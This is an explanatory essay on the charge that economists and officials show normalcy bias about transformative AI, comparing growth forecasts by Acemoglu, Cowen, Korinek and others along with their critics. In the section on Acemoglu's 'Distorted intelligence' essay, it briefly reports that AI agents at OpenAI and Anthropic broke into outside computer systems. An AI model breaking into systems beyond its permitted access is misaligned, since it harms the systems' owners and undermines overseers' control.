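# Normalcy bias about transformative AI among economists and policymakers

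## What the critics say, and what would count as bias

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect the future to resemble the past, and so to underestimate unprecedented events. Disaster researchers use the term for people who ignore a flood warning because no earlier flood reached their street. Several writers on artificial intelligence now argue that economists and government officials make a similar mistake when they expect advanced AI to behave like electricity or the internet, and therefore forecast only modest effects on growth and jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly survey of AI news, has made this argument most persistently.

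The forecasts do differ widely. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT has estimated that it will raise productivity by less than 1% over a decade. Models in which AI takes over a large part of human work predict much faster growth. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The default run of GATE, a model the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, adds roughly 30% a year, according to *On not feeling the AGI* (Mowshowitz, 2025).

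### Growth, productivity and "transformative" AI

Economists measure growth by the yearly change in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. A rise in the growth rate from 2% to 2.5% is half a percentage point. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the United States to grow 2.0% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, 28 years at 2.5%, five years at 15%, and less than three years at 30%.

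An economy can grow because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, tracks the latter. Nobody observes TFP directly, so economists compute it as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labor's share of income × growth of labor)

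Suppose labor earns 60% of income and capital 40%, and in some year hours worked rise by 0.5%, capital by 2.5% and output by 2.3%. Labor accounts for 0.3 points of that growth, capital for 1 point, and TFP for the remaining point. AI may also bring a great deal of new investment, which would add to GDP growth but isn't counted in a TFP forecast. Comparing TFP forecasts directly with GDP forecasts therefore makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is.

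A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads through most industries and keeps improving for decades. Transformative AI would do more, changing the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Industrial Revolution raised growth per person from close to zero to a percent or two a year, whereas electricity and computing arrived in economies that were already growing and did not obviously make them grow faster. Much of the disagreement is about which precedent applies to AI.

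### Mowshowitz and the "economic normal" world

In January 2025 Mowshowitz reviewed a podcast interview in which Dwarkesh Patel had pressed Cowen on growth. He wrote that he could make sense of the half-point forecast only if the whole conversation took place in an "AI Fizzle" and "economic normal" world, where AI does not advance far beyond its form at the time, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) never arrives, and the economy goes on along familiar lines. He objected to a forecaster reasoning inside that world without having argued that it is the one we are in. He did not call such a future impossible, and he allowed that it would still contain massive progress by the standards of any other technology.

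In a March 2025 post, he separated doubts about whether a capability will arrive (X) from the question of what follows once it has (the Y in "X leads to Y"). He thought that many people who dispute large growth numbers really doubt X. He also wrote that "serious people" who partly understand what is coming tend to publish low estimates and call them wildly bullish. The estimates are bullish only compared with what most economists expect.

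In that post he was mainly answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) as though it were the next big consumer product. So the habit he has in mind is not limited to economists. His own numbers were also rather rough. He relied on Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the estimate that automating 80% of non-physical tasks would add about 5.5 percentage points to annual growth. He granted that GATE, the model behind the 30% figure, leaves out regulation, law and social resistance, which he thought were the most interesting questions if AI does not advance rapidly.

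A reader commented that the post had left out an objection growth economists often raise. When productivity rises quickly for some products and not at all for others, the fast-improving products become cheap and people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. The slow-improving products then make up most of spending and largely determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect. GATE cannot show it because the model effectively has only one consumer good. Another reader replied that the same reasoning, applied to a farming society, would have ruled out 3% growth.

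The slow sector in this argument is a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. For example, if half of a process becomes instantaneous but the other half takes as long as before and cannot be replaced, output at most doubles.

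By April 2025 Mowshowitz was using a harsher name, "intelligence denialism," for the view that more intelligence would not add much. In *You Better Mechanize* he applied it to a claim by Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil that a lack of good reasoning does not hold the economy back. He conceded that reasoning is not the only bottleneck, but argued that better reasoning helps to remove the others, and that societies would hardly spend so much on education if they believed otherwise. Besiroglu and Erdil had founded a company that aims to automate all labor. They did not expect an AI able to replace any remote worker before about 2040, but they did expect explosive growth from full automation, so they were not assuming that the future would look like the past.

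### Does economics training cause it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a more specific diagnosis in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He thinks the concepts taught in an economics course make it harder to see what AGI would involve. By AGI he means a bundle of chips, software and robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies.

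Byrnes first objects to how economists apply the words "labor" and "capital". He argues that they class AGI as capital because it is not human, although it would behave much more like labor. He also disputes the expectation that its market would settle at an equilibrium price. Population growth does not make labor worthless, because the newcomers find new things to do, while growing output of a manufactured product makes each unit cheaper, because producers learn. AGI would have both properties, so its numbers could rise without exhausting the demand for its work, even as the cost of making more of it fell. Byrnes concludes that its market would have no equilibrium and would expand faster than anything in economic history. Finally, he objects to the focus on mutually beneficial trade, since a more powerful party sometimes does better by taking than by trading.

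His remaining point is that GDP is a poor gauge of change. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps other sectors expensive, the technology may transform daily life while barely changing GDP. Economists concede much of this. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the scenarios with 15% growth, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that it was "totally fair" to say GDP misses things people care about, and added that GDP rises when people hire more guards in response to more crime. This somewhat weakens the charge of bias, because a forecaster who predicts low growth may still expect the world to change drastically.

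Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed, and not strictly along professional lines. One economics professor agreed with him and reported that colleagues typically treat all future AI as a tool in people's hands "by an unspoken assumption". Another commenter defended the discipline, arguing that a market can clear at every moment while price and quantity keep changing, that economists have long studied growing economies of this kind, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the expansion. In this commenter's view, economists leave autonomous, company-founding AI out of their analysis because they do not expect AI to have such abilities, and the two sides disagree more about AI's capabilities than about economics.

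Byrnes's answer to that is more useful than the post. He wrote that it is "fine" for an economist to say that real AGI would have extreme consequences but is not coming soon, though he would still want that economist to admit to taking sides in a technical dispute among AI experts. He was criticizing economists who have never considered AGI as a possibility and who treat its strange consequences as proof that somebody has made a mistake. He admitted that he might be wrong about why those economists think as they do. His evidence was conversations and reading, which is enough to suggest that the blind spot exists but not to tell how common it is.

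### The charge against officials

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and the director of the financial-crisis documentary *Inside Job*, extended the criticism to government in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (February 2026). He accused economists of "tunnel vision", saying they picture smoothly self-adjusting markets, predict substantial but gradual productivity gains, and dismiss the extremes in both directions. He added that policymaking in the United States and Europe relies on bureaucratic processes too slow for AI. He also called technologists wildly optimistic about the benefits.

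Most of Ferguson's case against the economists is based on their record. He cites the deregulation of finance in the late 1990s and a 2004 article in which Glenn Hubbard and William Dudley argued, four years before the crash, that unregulated derivatives made the financial system safer. This record is a reason to distrust the profession's confidence, but it does little to show that a particular AI forecast is too low, and Ferguson does not critique one in detail. He also has a financial stake in the answer. He discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft, many AI startups and six AI venture funds.

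Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his newsletter Import AI in June 2026. He compared the true shape of the AI economy to a shark in a film, and the "general consensus economist and policy community" to the characters who have not noticed it. Clark granted that most economic data showed nothing especially unusual, with low unemployment and decent growth in the United States, but he cited the intuition of people who work on AI that the economy cannot stay normal. An official who reports that the figures look ordinary is describing them correctly, so the charge of normalcy bias can apply only to what that official predicts for later years.

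### An open argument for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, publicly argue for the view that these critics suspect others of holding without thought. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, holds that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. The title misleads some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They count both electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

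They divide progress into the invention of new AI methods, the building of products from those methods, and the spread of those products through firms and institutions. Fast progress at one stage does not mean fast progress at the next. They had earlier reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, in criminal justice for instance, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. A tool that the health software company Epic sold for detecting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help detect sepsis before a doctor suspects it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

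They draw on the economic historian Paul David for the example of electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos had still had little effect on productivity statistics, because putting electric power into an existing factory saved little. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

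A person with normalcy bias would also reason from precedent, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the precedent should hold: firms must reorganize, much of their knowledge is unwritten, and nobody is allowed to experiment quickly in dangerous fields. Opponents can dispute each reason, for example by arguing that capable AI would do much of the reorganizing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that their conclusion holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

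Opponents have offered evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a 2024 study in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But that study counts users, and Narayanan and Kapoor had based their argument on hours of use. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, makes a stronger objection. The essay had cited the large amount of hand-written code behind social media feeds as work that general AI methods had not removed. A year later, some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written about 90% of itself. Yet the reply concedes that the essay may be completely right about diffusion. The changes in software have weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and later evidence may weaken it further. Being wrong in this way is not a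 bias, because they gave reasons that could be tested against events.

### How to tell a bias from an argument

Forecasters may predict modest growth because they expect AI to have limited capabilities, because they expect a given level of capability to add little to growth, or out of habit. Only habit is normalcy bias, but outsiders may not be able to tell which reason led to a forecast, since all three can produce the same number.

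Academic forecasts often assume limited AI capability. The economist Tom Cunningham observed that Acemoglu's forecast, and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of about 1% a year, both effectively assume that AI will get no better than it already is. Cunningham (2025) knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, modest progress in AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, while extreme progress leads to growth of 15% a year. An economist who accepts this model but expects modest progress could therefore make a forecast close to Cowen's.

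Other economists expect AI to become very capable but doubt that explosive growth will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4% or 5%, about double the usual rate, so they do expect substantial change. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have a model in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces results like theirs to "weak links", the bottlenecks described above. Such results rest on a view of how production works, which may be mistaken, rather than on a failure to imagine change.

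Forecasters are relying on habit if their growth forecast stays near 2% whether AI can draft an email or run a company, or if they can give no reason for the number beyond its familiarity. Conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a stated scenario came true, are a good way to check for this because they set aside the dispute about AI's capabilities. Someone who accepts very capable AI for the sake of argument and still answers 2% should explain what would hold growth back.

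Strong starting beliefs make the test harder to apply. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk magazine, 2026) suggests that the two camps remain divided, even when they have incentives to agree, because they start from different beliefs and not because they disagree about AI. An economist who looks back one century sees steady growth through every new technology, while someone who looks back ten thousand years sees growth speed up enormously. Choosing the shorter record is defensible if the economist can explain why it is the better guide and what evidence would change that judgment.

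The test also needs dates, because people can't be faulted for not revising their estimates in response to something that has not happened yet. Mowshowitz took this into account in January 2025, noting that Cowen had recorded the interview before OpenAI announced o3, a large advance in reasoning at the time. He guessed that Cowen's estimate had probably gone up a little since.

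## Acemoglu's estimate: less than 1% more productivity in ten years

Acemoglu built his forecast from four numbers and gave a source for each, so it is easier to test than most. He circulated the paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in 2024 and published it in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025.

### How the estimate works

The calculation uses a result called Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total TFP by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of the economy. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu applied the theorem to the tasks that make up people's jobs:

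TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average saving on the total cost of those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that about 4.6% of tasks were both exposed to AI and cost-effective to automate. He started from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, who rated occupational tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Weighted by their contribution to GDP, about 20% of tasks were exposed in this sense. But a firm will not automate a task if the system costs more than the worker, so he multiplied the 20% by 23%, which is roughly the share of exposed work that Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found cost-effective to automate in a study of computer vision.

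Acemoglu estimated the cost saving from two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing assignments in 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu averaged the two figures to get 27%. Because AI reduces labor costs but not the cost of offices or equipment, he multiplied this by labor's share of costs, about 57%, to get a saving of roughly 15% of total cost.

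The estimated productivity gain is 4.6% × 15.4%, or about 0.7% over ten years. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution (2024), quoted 0.71% from the April 2024 draft. The published version has 0.66%, because Acemoglu adjusted labor's share to 53.5% to reflect the industries where AI is most useful.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is clear and context matters little. Other tasks have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from, and the right decision depends on circumstances that are hard to write down, as when a doctor treats a patient with an unusual set of symptoms. He assumed that AI would save less on these tasks, which lowered the estimate to about 0.55%.

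The effect on GDP is larger, because higher productivity also encourages investment. In a standard growth model, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so the full effect on GDP equals the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. Dividing 0.66% by 57% gives about 1.2%. A bigger investment boom would add somewhat more. In a Fortune interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported the GDP gain as 1% or 1.5%.

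### What other inputs would give

The formula can show how far its inputs would have to move to change the forecast much. The scenarios here are illustrations, not Acemoglu's own. If AI took on 10% of tasks at the same 15% saving, TFP would rise by about 1.5% in ten years, or 0.15 points a year. If every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be about 3%. For TFP to grow by half a point a year, or about 5% over the decade, AI would have to take on about a third of all tasks. Larger savings alone would not raise TFP that much, because even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for free, the formula would give only 4.6% in ten years.

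Other economists have put their own numbers into nearly the same formula. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu helps direct, shows his inputs alongside those of Aghion and Bunel and the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
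| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 0.30 in logs (26%) | 0.45 in logs (36%) | 0.80 in logs (55%) |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

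Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which give higher figures than ordinary percentages when savings are large. Their modest scenario uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and produces almost the same result, but four years sooner. Their extreme scenario gives a TFP gain about twenty times as large. Assumptions about AI's capabilities and its spread can therefore account for most of the difference between the extreme scenario's result and Acemoglu's.

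*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the formula with experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It projects that each year of progress in AI models will cut the time a task takes by a further 8%, so that after ten years workers are 175% more productive at exposed tasks. Multiplying this by 19.9% of tasks and a labor share of 57% gives a productivity gain of about 20%.

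That figure is too high because it treats a 175% increase in productivity as a 175% cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same job, and using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%. The calculation also drops Acemoglu's condition that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, and restoring it lowers the gain to about 1.7%. That condition therefore affects the estimate more than ten years of better models. It is also probably the most outdated of his inputs, because Svanberg and colleagues were pricing vision systems that a firm would have to build for a particular task, whereas a general model spreads its development cost over millions of users.

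### Objections, and Acemoglu's reasons

The simplest objection is that the data are old. The participants in the writing experiment used the first public version of ChatGPT, and the ratings of exposed tasks also date from 2023. Acemoglu was forecasting to 2034, yet, as Cunningham noted, he assumed almost no further progress. He has defended this as an attempt to replace the AI industry's "crazy estimates" with measured quantities. That was a fair aim in 2024, when there was little else to measure. But assuming that capability will stay fixed is also a forecast, and measurements of early ChatGPT are a poor basis for predicting what a model will do in 2034.

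A second group of critics objects to what Acemoglu left out. In his model, AI can raise productivity in four ways, as Maxwell Tabarrok explains in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. It can take over tasks from people. It can make people better at the tasks they keep, as the steam shovel did for construction workers. It can improve work that machines already do, and it can create new tasks, as the internet did for digital marketers. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the last two. Tabarrok finds the omission of new tasks strange because Acemoglu had used the same model in an earlier paper on how new tasks contribute to growth.

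The economics blogger Noah Smith discussed the argument in *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* on his blog, Noahpinion. In a July 2026 post there, he wrote that Acemoglu reached his low estimate by "arbitrarily assuming away parts of his own model". Smith does not believe that an economic upheaval is imminent. In the same post, he argued that AI had not visibly reduced employment and that doing nothing might be the best economic policy.

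"Arbitrarily" is a little unfair, since Acemoglu did give reasons. He thought generative AI would mostly affect tasks that computers hadn't already taken over, which leaves little to gain from improving automated work. He worried that some new tasks would be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, and would add to GDP without making anyone better off. He thought AI could create valuable new tasks for workers, but only if the industry stopped concentrating on automation. He also doubted that discoveries from faster scientific research would reach the economy on a large scale within ten years.

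Acemoglu's reason for leaving out new tasks is weaker than the others. If some new tasks are harmful, the estimate should subtract that harm but still count the benefits. In July 2026 he told Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, that AI would raise productivity both by cutting the cost of existing work and by making new things possible. The 2024 estimate counts only the cost savings. He also cited research by David Autor and co-authors that connects 40% to 50% of the work Americans now do to new tasks. That share built up over many decades, so we can't infer from it how much a single decade of AI would add.

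### What Acemoglu said in 2026

In June 2026 Acemoglu still stood by his old figures. Lichtenberg reported his estimate as a 0.55% productivity gain over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. Acemoglu said that for really large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", and he doubted that AGI was close. He thought current models could not read the mood of a room or connect distant ideas across fields, and that they failed where human judgment is most valuable.

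Three weeks later he sounded less sure about capability. On July 14, the day after the release of a statement on AI's economic effects that Acemoglu had signed, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the past year's acceleration had surprised him. He singled out agentic models, which carry out a series of steps on their own, and their skill at coding and simple cognitive work. He still called it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But he said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge.

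It isn't clear how this 10% compares with his earlier numbers. If he meant tasks that firms will find it profitable to hand to AI, he had roughly doubled his estimate of 4.6%. If he meant everything AI will be technically able to do, 10% is half of what he assumed in 2024. The first reading fits his surprise much better. But doubling the share of tasks raises the ten-year gain only to about 1.5%, as calculated above, so he could be very worried about jobs and still expect little extra growth.

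On July 15, Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise the 2024 estimates. Acemoglu said yes, "but not radically". He said that models had advanced faster than he expected, but that the applications built on them had developed "pretty sluggishly", and that small and medium-sized firms need products they can buy and use without much adaptation. When Cowen suggested half a point of extra productivity growth a year, Acemoglu called it "an amazing thing" and said he wished it were so. He expected an unremarkable decade overall, with one or two years of very rapid growth.

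By August, Acemoglu was criticizing people who dismiss AI altogether. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that you would need to have your "head in the sand" to think a model merely strings together plausible words, and he praised AI's work on mathematical proofs. He now doubted models' reliability, saying they needed "a lot of detailed babysitting", and he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Employment in customer service, for example, had barely changed.

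Acemoglu (2026) developed the point about reliability in the autumn, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems, and he took this as a sign that the labs might be producing something other than superintelligence. He suspected that the models were "a brittle house of cards", more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. The economist Joshua Gans replied that an AI system could be both superintelligent and distorted. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) also reprints a question from October in which Acemoglu agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative".

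Gans is right that breaking into a computer system is not a sign of low ability. But reliability matters as much as ability for a productivity forecast. A firm that has to check everything an agent does saves less on each task and may decide not to use the agent at all.

### How his doubts look in December 2026

Acemoglu's doubts about AI's capabilities now look mistaken. In June he said that models cannot connect distant ideas, which is hard to reconcile with two results in mathematics. Moll and Imas pointed in September to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Agents also often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

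But mathematics and programming, though hard for people, are easy to learn in the sense of Acemoglu's 2024 paper, because a computer can check a proof or run a program and so give a model a clear signal of success. We can infer less from progress in these fields about how well AI will manage a team or treat a patient, where nobody can score each decision as clearly. Here Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than the numbers he attached to it.

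The evidence on adoption is also more favorable to Acemoglu. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that firms were adopting AI rapidly but that most used it little or not at all. They judged its effect on productivity to be small so far, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that began before generative AI spread. Acemoglu would have predicted these findings for mid-2026, but so would most people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s, so the paper does little to settle which forecast is right.

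Acemoglu does not fit the simplest charge of normalcy bias, because his forecast depends on what AI can do. He accepts that something close to AGI could bring huge gains, and his formula gives a high estimate if one assumes a large share of tasks and large savings. He has also admitted to being surprised and has raised his estimate slightly, though he has not published a new number.

The charge is stronger against his use of precedent. When Cowen brought up the productivity boom of the late 1990s, Acemoglu answered that it had followed 20 years of investment in computing, and that growth from the mid-1970s to 2008 was not especially rapid overall. He expects "exactly the same thing" from AI between 2024 and 2034. The slow spread of computers is a reason for caution, but computers could not write their own software. Acemoglu told Cowen that AI agents might produce the missing applications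 within two or three years, and that this would be a "game-changer", but he did not quantify it.

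## Cowen's forecast: half a percentage point more growth a year

Cowen expects AI models to keep improving, whereas Acemoglu forecast little growth largely because he assumed they would stay much as they were. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Cowen described most economists and social scientists as "blind and asleep" to the promise of strong AI, and said that he trusts the AI experts on what their models will be able to do. But he doubts that the economy can put such models to use quickly, so his case depends almost entirely on how much growth a given capability would bring.

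### How the number has moved

In 2023 Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States, which he considered a large effect. In the Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he calculated that an income of $80,000 per person becomes about $215,000 after 50 years of 2% growth, but about $275,000 at 2.5%. The Industrial Revolution changed the world because growth continued for generations. Cowen noted that Britain grew by only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, and by 2.4% in its strongest period, 1831 to 1873.

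By the time Cowen spoke to Patel, he had settled on half a percentage point, the top of his range. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gave the same number alongside a list of arguments and called it "very much a guess". In January 2026 he still expected AI to raise GDP more slowly than many people hope, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of an interview with him.

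Cowen sounded more confident in July 2026, when he spoke with Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler. He said that productivity growth had risen by at least half a percentage point in the computing boom of 1995 to 1998, and that he would be "shocked" if present-day AI did not do at least as much. Half a point had been the top of his 2023 range, and he now treated it as something like a minimum. The comparison is loose, because this remark was about productivity in a boom of a few years and the earlier forecasts were about GDP over decades. But he was talking about AI that already exists, and he gave no higher figure for future AI.

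### Cost disease

Cowen's first argument is cost disease, also called the Baumol effect. It works partly through wages. When workers in one sector become more productive, they earn more, and employers elsewhere must then pay more to keep staff who are no more productive than before. Cowen told Patel that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy, though he was guessing at the figures. He said better users of AI might need 30 years to replace them, and pointed to university faculty senates as evidence.

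Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. He argued that if AI can supply a thousand times as many workers to every barbershop, as well as to Google, nobody has to compete for them. Cowen answered that barbers are only an example, and that if production needs five inputs and one becomes abundant, the other four limit output more than before.

Another reply, from *Taking AGI literally bananas (2026)*, is that people can stop buying the slow product. For 200 years they have been replacing local tailors, musicians and furniture-makers with catalogs, recordings and television. This is less likely in the sectors Cowen names, where governments and insurers pay many of the bills and the law often reserves the work for licensed people.

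Mowshowitz complained in his January 2025 review of the interview that Cowen's own expectations implied more than half a point of growth, as long as AI is allowed to proceed at all. The arithmetic of cost disease partly supports him. If half of the economy gains nothing from AI, the other half has to grow only one point a year faster to add half a point overall, which is a small increase for industries that Cowen expects to change very quickly. Cowen's answer, as TBPN Digest summarizes it, is that these industries become a smaller share of the economy as they become more efficient, so the same improvement adds less to overall growth each year.

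### Drug approval and the "lump of intelligence"

Cowen argues that if AI multiplies the number of good ideas for drugs by ten, patients still won't get ten times as many drugs until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can approve them faster. He told Patel that a drug might take 10 years instead of 20.

If the same were true of new technology in general, the effect would roughly match his forecast. An economy that normally grows 2% a year and gets ten years ahead of schedule is 22% larger than it would have been, and an extra half point of growth a year adds that much in about 40 years. This assumes that AI only makes new technology arrive sooner. If AI also produced more drugs, or better ones, growth would be higher.

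Patel suggested that AI could write the best report the FDA has ever seen. That would help with paperwork, but clinical trials would still take time to show whether a drug works in people. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, Cowen lists other bottlenecks, including energy, data, regulation, "human stupidity" and sluggish institutions, and says that they matter more as AI gets stronger. He also expects a "massive fight" with people who see the benefits of AI but do not want their world to change.

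Mowshowitz called this reasoning the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so every new worker or machine takes somebody's job. Mowshowitz objects that Cowen treats the useful work for intelligence as nearly used up, when a larger supply of intelligence would have new uses, including finding ways around the bottlenecks.

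The label is a little unfair, because Cowen's claim that extra intelligence is worth less while other inputs stay scarce is ordinary diminishing returns. The harder question is whether intelligence can produce more of the scarce inputs. Mowshowitz accepted energy as a plausible bottleneck, but thought reaching that limit would imply a lot of growth. Cowen's best counterexample is clean water, which most of sub-Saharan Africa still cannot rely on, although the knowledge needed to provide it is not scarce.

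### AI as extra population

Setting AI aside, Patel also asked Cowen what would happen to growth if the world's labor force doubled tomorrow. Cowen wasn't sure the difference would be noticeable. He had argued in 2023 that South Korea, China and India had brought an enormous amount of talent into the world economy, yet American growth was higher on average in the 1960s than in recent times. He gave Patel the example of Renaissance Florence, which produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people.

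This is a fair warning that talent alone may not speed up the richest economies, although nobody can observe how slowly the United States would have grown without the newcomers. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a new engineer in India adds both to the world's output and to the number of people who share it, while an AI worker adds only to output. Income per person could therefore rise even if AI never invented anything. But AI workers need chips and electricity, so bottlenecks could still limit the gains.

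Cowen's position on experts is awkward. He cited the growth economist Charles Jones as an expert who did not predict very rapid growth, but rejected Jones's model, in which population is the main input, because "far too much" depends on that one factor. Patel noted that the model produces explosive growth if population increases enough.

### The O-ring model

The O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes work in which the weakest contributor determines the result. Cowen gives the example of a basketball team whose worst defender keeps leaving an opponent free to shoot. He expects people to become the weakest contributors wherever they work with AI.

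Cowen predicted that most of the extra intelligence in better models would be wasted when they worked with people, because human mistakes would still limit the results. For example, suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and AI does nine of them while a person who succeeds 80% of the time does the tenth. If AI gets each of its steps right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 73% of the time. Perfect AI would raise that only to 80%.

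A firm could avoid the problem by giving the tenth step to AI as well, and it would have a strong incentive to do so. The O-ring argument holds only where the law, customers or the limits of AI keep a person involved. So although Cowen is optimistic about AI, his forecast depends partly on AI remaining limited, and that assumption looks weaker now that agents often finish a day's worth of programming on their own.

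Cowen also cites evidence that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. But a scientist's wages leave out most of what a discovery is worth to everyone else. Mowshowitz's remark that societies would hardly spend so much on education if reasoning mattered little also applies here. Cowen explains the evidence by saying that success takes a rare combination of traits, including determination as well as IQ. When Patel replied that AI could have the other traits too, Cowen readily agreed that it would be conscientious, then moved on to discussing clinical trials.

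### Electricity, steady growth and market prices

Cowen compares AI to "Star Trek technology" that has landed in our backyard, and says people must learn to combine it with everything else they do. He expects it to spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to 40 years. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how railroads at first increased the number of horses in the United States, because goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses. Similarly, AI may for a time increase demand for people who do the steps it can't.

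Cowen says he sides with AI experts on AI and with those who study the spread of technology on how it spreads. Mowshowitz headed his reply "The Experts are Wrong But Trust Them Anyway". But the people who study diffusion are largely the economists and social scientists who Cowen thinks are paying too little attention to AI. Their record is also a less reliable guide if AI can do some of the reorganizing itself.

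Cowen also points out that economic growth in North America has rarely been far from 2% a year, through wars, a depression and many inventions. He admits that he cannot explain this, and advises anyone else who can't to be wary of forecasts far from 2%. A contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* calculates that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, enough to go "from covered wagons to rocket ships".

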